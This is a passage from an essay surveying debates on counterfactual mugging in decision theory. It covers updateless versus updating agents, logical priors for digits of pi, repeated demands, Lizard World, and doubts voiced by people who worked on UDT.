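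Before anyone receives a marble, a policy of accepting is worth $2 on average. A copy who receives a marble and updates on it thinks tails is 90 per cent likely, and values the deal at (0.9 × −$1) + (0.1 × $5) = −$0.40. All the copies with marbles therefore refuse, and the account misses an average of $2 a game.

Suppose more generally that a proportion p of the copies receive marbles on tails and a proportion 1 − p on heads. A copy who updates values the deal at 5 − 6p dollars, and so refuses whenever p is above 5/6. As p approaches 1, the game approaches Nesov's, where the offer is made only on tails and the answer also determines what happens on heads.

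Someone who is only 90 per cent sure the coin landed tails can't refuse on the ground that heads is impossible. If they would accept the deal then because the policy is a good one, they have to explain why becoming certain changes the answer. A person who updates consistently avoids this problem by refusing in both games, but they have to accept that ten copies of them would regularly forgo money.

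### Committing if you can, refusing if you can't

Anthony DiGiovanni accepts costs of this kind. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) defends a follower of EDT who also updates on facts about their own position, such as being awake now or being one of several copies. DiGiovanni thinks you should commit to paying Omega if you get the chance, but should refuse to pay if you never had that chance.

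DiGiovanni's main example is a pair of bets on a fair coin. To use convenient sums, suppose Beauty first takes a bet in which she wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. She then goes to sleep, and wakes once if the coin landed heads or twice if it landed tails, with no memory of any earlier waking. Each time she wakes, she can take a second bet, in which she loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. If she considers tails twice as likely on waking, both bets look good, but if she takes every bet, she loses $2 whichever way the coin landed.

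DiGiovanni says that if Beauty could commit herself beforehand, she should commit to taking only the first bet. If she couldn't, she makes no mistake by taking the second when she wakes, because EDT compares only the options she still has. The same goes for Omega's offer. After tails, you can no longer commit yourself before the toss, and the world where the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist".

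In the comments, one reader found it strange that updating could be correct if hardly anyone would end up doing it, since agents who can rewrite themselves will mostly have stopped updating long ago. DiGiovanni replied that those agents had predecessors who bound them not to update, and that an agent with no such predecessor has no reason to copy them.

The reader then imagined you regretting that you made no resolution at fifteen. You would have made one if you had known about these problems, so its absence is a historical accident that you could correct by acting as if you had made it. DiGiovanni holds that the absence is a mistake only from the perspective of a hypothetical earlier self, which isn't your perspective now. This position is consistent, and it matches most people's intuition after the coin lands tails. Its drawback is that two people with the same beliefs and values about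 Omega's offer should act differently if one of them happened to make a resolution years ago.

DiGiovanni's *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026) argues that a strong feeling that you should choose some option is not itself a reason to choose it. The feeling can only help you find reasons, which you then have to assess on their own merits. The paper also argues that you can't settle a dispute between decision theories by asking which one wins, because they disagree about what winning under uncertainty is. It doesn't discuss Omega's coin, but its points count equally against the argument that you should refuse because paying feels absurd and the argument that you should pay because payers are richer on average.

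Schmied proposes a compromise in *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*. As soon as you can, you make one "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. When Omega asks for the $100, you pay out of loyalty to your past self, and you can still agree with the refuser that paying is irrational as a choice. Schmied accepts that this loyalty could be very demanding. In a case adapted from MacAskill, you can see a live bomb in one of two boxes. A nearly infallible predictor would almost certainly have left that box empty for someone committed to taking it, so the commitment requires you to take it and burn to death.

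Wei Dai objected in the comments to giving up the word "rational" so easily. Dai would rather look for an account on which you should always do what is rational than one on which you should force your future self to be irrational. Schmied replied that rationality might have two sides, one concerned with choices and the other with commitments. Schmied also did not think the compromise ultimately works, because a full justification requires saying which possible worlds are real or matter.

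Nearly everyone agrees that you should commit to paying if you can, so some people think the dispute is mostly about wording. That is plausible for people who have already committed and will keep their commitment. But someone who learns of the game and the result at the same time, and has made no commitment, still has to decide whether to hand over $100.

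## Which prior to use: mathematical coins, repeated demands and learning

If you pay Omega because paying was the better policy by your prior, you need a sensible prior. Nesov's story seems to require only that the prior give heads and tails an even chance. But a prior you held before hearing of Omega would also allow for other strange predictors, some of which might reward people for refusing.

One of Nesov's readers invented such a predictor in 2009 and called it No-mega. It is as honest and reliable as Omega, but it asks you for nothing. It predicts what you would have done if Omega had asked you for $100, and gives you $10,000 if you would have refused. Suppose a box contains No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Before you open it, a policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − p) dollars, and refusing is worth 10,000p dollars. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33.

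Someone who updates can reasonably reply that they have met Omega, and that this is no evidence that a No-mega exists. A follower of UDT can't use this reply in that form, because their answer to Omega also determines what No-mega would have given them. If they dismiss No-mega because they have met Omega, they should also dismiss heads because they know the coin landed tails.

They have to argue instead that No-mega had little weight to begin with. One argument is that another predictor might reward people who would have paid, and if it is about as likely as No-mega, the two cancel out. Another is that No-mega is less simple than Omega, because any description of No-mega has to include a description of Omega. A Solomonoff prior halves the weight of a hypothesis for every extra bit needed to describe it, so 100 extra bits would make No-mega 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely than Omega. Both arguments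 seem reasonable to me as far as No-mega goes, but they are about which prior to have, and someone with a different prior could consistently refuse to pay.

### A digit of pi in place of the coin

The choice of prior gets harder when a mathematical fact replaces the coin toss. In Nesov's follow-up post, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Omega asks you for $100 because the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, 8, is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you would pay when it is even. Before learning the digit, you would presumably consider odd and even equally likely. But the digit could only have been 8, and you may be able to check it.

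The post grew out of an argument about whether you could win by doing the arithmetic. Nesov's opponent proposed working out the digit, then refusing if it is even and paying if it is odd. If it is even, you keep your $100. If it is odd, Omega's simulation of you does the same calculation and pays, so Omega gives you $10,000.

Nesov answered that Omega wants to know what you would do if the digit were even. To find out, Omega performs "surgery" on your decision procedure by replacing the result of your calculation with "even" and running the rest. For example, the 10,001st digit is 5, which is odd. In a game about that digit, someone who would refuse to pay if it were even still fails Omega's test and gets nothing. You are then back to choosing between the two original policies.

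A reader asked whether you should also pay if Omega's fact were about the number 0, and how Omega could work out what you would do if 0 were odd. The reader thought such questions had no objective answer, so Omega's verdict would depend on arbitrary details of its program. However, what you would do if someone *told* you that the digit was even does have an objective answer, because Omega can run your decision procedure on that message. Nesov replied that a distant digit of pi is easier to isolate than whether 1 is even, because the digit is independent of most of what you know, but was willing to extend the surgery to such questions too.

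The post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* (2012) explains why it is hard to pay when Omega's coin is a difficult mathematical fact but refuse when it is an easy one. Suppose you can't compute the millionth digit of pi and are writing an AI that can. You think the digit is equally likely to be odd or even, so you would want the AI to pay if Omega asks. But the digit may be as obvious to the AI as 2 + 2 = 4, and paying would then be like giving up money for the sake of a world where 2 + 2 = 5. If the AI refuses for that reason, it isn't the one you wanted to write. Reflective consistency therefore seems to require a "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that the AI keeps using even after it has worked out which are true.

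Participants at a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to construct a logical prior. They wanted an agent that would pay Omega when the coin was a digit of pi, but would still calculate the digit if someone offered it an ordinary bet. An agent that treats odd and even as equally likely would take the ordinary bet without calculating the digit. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes a solution in which the agent chooses a program to run instead of choosing an answer. The best program for an ordinary bet calculates the digit first, while the best program for Omega's offer pays.

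The agent rates each program by sampling proofs about what would happen if it ran that program. It draws the proofs from several mathematical theories, some of which may contradict themselves, such as ordinary arithmetic plus a false statement about a digit of pi. The method gives the desired answers if the agent starts with suitable weights for the theories, but someone still has to choose the weights.

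### How much mathematics to ignore

The contributor who distinguished all-upside from mixed-upside cases in 2018 thought that mixed-upside reasoning fails for mathematical coins. An agent has to ignore enough mathematics to pay but know enough to understand Omega's offer, and no rule determines how much it should work out. If the coin is whether some large number is prime, for example, it is unclear how many quick primality tests the agent should run before it settles on a policy.

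Whether you should pay can depend on how many tests you run. Suppose the number has 100 digits, "prime" counts as heads, and Omega asks for $100 because the number is not prime. With these stakes, paying is the better policy only if the chance of heads is above 1 in 101. Only about 1 in 230 numbers of that size is prime, so you refuse. If you notice that the number is odd, the chance rises to about 1 in 115, and you still refuse. If you also notice that it isn't divisible by 3, the chance is about 1 in 77 and you should pay. A complete test would then show that the number isn't prime, and you would refuse again unless you ignored the result.

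One reader suggested that you start from your uncertainty about how Omega chose its mathematical fact rather than your uncertainty about the fact itself. The contributor objected that you might then give up money for a world you considered extremely unlikely, just because Omega had considered it likely. The reader came to agree that you probably shouldn't pay over a fact as simple as whether the second prime number is 4. But how Omega chose still matters, because if it searches for complicated falsehoods to use as heads, you shouldn't pay even if you can't tell that they are false.

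Another reader built a formal model in which the agent does pay. The agent can find only short proofs, while Omega can find medium-length ones, which are enough to simulate the agent completely. Determining how the coin landed takes a long proof. If the coin landed heads, Omega pays $10,000 if it can prove the statement "if the coin landed tails, the agent pays".

The agent searches for short proofs of what each choice would bring on tails and on heads, then takes the choice with the higher total. It can prove that paying brings −$100 on tails and $10,000 on heads, a total of $9,900. Refusing could do better only if Omega proved that the agent pays on tails when it actually refuses. But Omega can also prove that the agent refuses. Together, the two proofs would give a medium-length proof that the coin landed heads. By assumption no such proof exists, so the agent pays.

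The model's author found this unsatisfactory because the agent doesn't know that the coin is hard. For all it can tell, there might be a medium-length proof of heads. In that case "if the coin landed tails, the agent pays" would be provable for every agent, since anything follows from a false assumption, and Omega would reward refusers too. To rule this out, the agent would have to show that medium-length proofs never lead to a contradiction, which it can't do with short proofs. It pays only because paying is the only option whose outcome it can work out.

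The contributor replied that an agent might guess from experience that a coin is hard, much as cryptographers assume that certain problems are hard. The model's author then suggested that the agent think for a short, fixed time, choose a program that looks good and run it. But this brings back the question of when to stop, because an agent that thinks too briefly may choose a terrible program and one that thinks too long will find out how the coin landed.

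*Doubts about Updatelessness*, which is mostly a write-up of a discussion with Demski, offers a partial rule, which is to learn everything that Omega will hold fixed when it imagines the other result. Suppose Omega pays $2 on heads to someone who would pay $1 on tails. Beforehand, you can look at a signal that is equally likely to indicate heads or tails and is right 75 per cent of the time. On average, you make 50 cents if you always pay and 62.5 cents if you pay only when the signal indicates heads. This works as long as Omega assumes the same signal when it predicts what you would do on the other result.

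The rule is hard to apply to pi because nobody can say what else would stay fixed if one digit were different. An agent might compute the digit in many ways, some of them disguised, and Omega's surgery might miss a few. Suppose two agents play a game about a digit that is in fact odd. Omega changes all of the first agent's calculations, so in the prediction that agent believes the digit is even and refuses to pay. Omega misses most of the second agent's calculations, so that agent still believes the digit is odd, thinks a policy of paying on even digits will cost it almost nothing, and pays. Omega rewards only the second agent, purely because of how that agent does arithmetic. The post concludes that the problem is unfair. This objection is strong against the version with surgery, but weaker if Omega only predicts how you would respond to being told that the digit is even.

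### The same toss every week

Even with an ordinary coin, the prior can cause trouble if Omega repeats its demand. Abram Demski opens *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) with a case in which you pay Omega, but it returns every week, forever, to ask for another $100 over the same toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 for every week in which you would have paid on tails.

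A follower of UDT pays every time. Heads and tails are still equally likely under the prior, so each payment still has an expected value of $4,950. After a hundred weeks, you will have given Omega $10,000 over a result you have known for almost two years, and Demski expects many people to feel foolish by then. But one reader compared the case to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and another said that paying every time seemed fine. Demski conceded that the example only persuades people who already share the intuition.

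Demski finds another example, Lizard World, more persuasive. Suppose your prior gave you a 50 per cent chance of ending up in a world of lizards instead of on Earth. The lizards greatly reward anyone whose policy is to update and choose accordingly. If you are on Earth and Omega asks for $100, under UDT you should refuse if the lizards' reward is large enough, even though you can see that there are no lizards. The lizards play the same role as No-mega, but this example is about learning. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what sort of world it is in, and a broad prior gives some weight to many strange worlds. People who say that UDT pays Omega are assuming that none of these worlds changes its decision.

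One commenter objected that ordinary updating has the same problem, since you might avoid apples all your life because your prior says a god will reward you for it after death. Demski agreed that a bad prior can mislead anyone, but thought the problem was worse for UDT. Someone who updates can lower the probability of the god as evidence comes in, while a follower of UDT never reduces the weight of Lizard World in response to evidence.

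Demski therefore considers a principle called Eventual Learning. At time t, the agent follows UDT with a prior updated on everything it observed up to an earlier time f(t). Because f(t) grows without limit, the agent eventually updates on every fact it observes. With a delay of a year, it would pay Omega for about a year and then stop. It could still learn to pay in a series of muggings that each used a new coin. Demski offers the principle mainly to show that UDT can refuse to learn, and doesn't claim that rationality requires it.

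The obvious objection is that such an agent would want to rewrite itself. Before the toss, it can foresee that it will stop paying after a year. By its prior, it loses $4,950 on average for every payment it will then refuse, so it would rather become an agent that never updates. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* states the usual conclusion that if an agent would turn itself into a follower of UDT, its designers should have used UDT from the start.

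Demski answered that no theorem showed that a UDT agent would leave itself unchanged either. An agent with a broad prior might realize that the prior was full of nonsense and rewrite itself so that it could learn. One commenter thought a UDT agent probably would want to change itself, for a different reason. Your decision now may be correlated with different things than your future self's decision, so you may not want to leave the decision to your future self.

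Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, have since sketched proofs that UDT leaves itself unchanged under certain conditions. For the version that chooses a whole policy at once, they assume that the world rewards agents only for how they behave, not for how they think. A policy that involves self-rewriting is then worth exactly as much as one that behaves the same way without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has already chosen its whole policy has no later decisions to trust. Their result for the version that chooses one action at a time needs the further assumption that the agent's separate choices fit together well, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

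These results weaken Demski's answer from the year before. They don't solve Lizard World, because the agent judges every change by its original prior. If that prior is bad, the agent will keep acting on it.

Demski's second answer seems better to me. A decision problem stipulates that the prior is correct, but in life we are still working out which prior to use. If you wanted an AI to use the human prior and had narrowed it down to two candidates, you would want the AI to find out which one is right and use it, not to treat them as equally likely forever. People are in a similar position with their own priors, so they have a reason to revise them. The proposal's 2023 predecessor, *Open-minded updatelessness*, likewise let you revise the prior when you thought of new possibilities or changed your mind about how to set priors.

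Bargaining might also explain why you should pay Omega a few times and then stop. Suppose you start with $500 and Omega will ask five times. You maximize the product of your wealth on heads and your wealth on tails, rather than their average. A standard model of bargaining recommends this if each side gets nothing without an agreement.

| Times you pay | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
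|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

By this measure you should pay twice. Demski admits the idea is hand-wavy. The version of you on tails only loses by paying, so it has no reason to agree unless the payments are part of some larger bargain.

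In a later essay, *Coherent Care*, Demski still thinks it is better to accept Omega's deal, but calls the need for a prior "a real cost of UDT". CDT and EDT need only your current beliefs, while UDT also needs someone to decide what goes into the prior, including which mathematical truths it already contains.

### Doubts from people who worked on UDT

Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, had become unsure by 2023 whether it was on the right track. Dai listed seven unsolved problems and concluded that work on UDT had mostly shown decision theory to be more puzzling than anyone had realized.

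One problem concerns self-regarding values, which are about what happens to you in particular. These values can change when your position does. If someone is about to copy you, you may want the copies to share your money equally, but afterwards each copy may want it all. UDT avoids this conflict by evaluating whole worlds, in which no person counts as "you". But humans seem to have self-regarding values, and it isn't clear what they should do about them. This matters for Omega's offer because a person who refuses to pay may care only about the person standing there with $100.

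Mathematical coins are also on Dai's list, along with a related problem about commitments. In 2024 Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on these questions, explained how the two are connected. If you might face a mugging over the trillionth digit of pi, you have a reason not to learn the digit, because knowing it could stop you from paying. But you also have reasons to learn it, since mathematics is useful in many other ways. Soto thinks this conflict between learning and keeping to a good policy is fundamental. You can't escape it by learning everything and then deciding what to ignore, because what you have learned will influence that decision.

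The conflict also arises in bargaining. In a game of chicken, the player who commits to driving straight wins if the other player finds out and swerves. A player who studies the opponent first may discover that the opponent has already committed and have to give way, so both have a reason to commit before thinking much about the game. If both commit, they crash. Soto therefore doubts that even superintelligent AI systems would all settle on being highly updateless, and thinks it might be bad news if they did.

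Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn whatever it likes and then respond as its past self would have wanted. His reply seems right for facts like the result of a coin toss, because you can decide in advance how to respond to heads and to tails. It is less convincing for mathematics, because you have to calculate what your past self would have wanted, and you still have to decide which mathematical results that calculation may use.

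In the discussion of Soto's argument, one reader proposed updating on your own calculations but not on what you observe. You would then pay Omega over a coin, but refuse over a digit of pi once you had worked it out. Soto doubted that calculation and observation can be sharply separated, and worried that agents who ignored the rule could exploit those who followed it. The reader accepted that the rule would sometimes cost you money. If you expected a mugging over a digit you hadn't yet computed, you could still try to bind yourself to pay, as a follower of EDT might before an ordinary toss.
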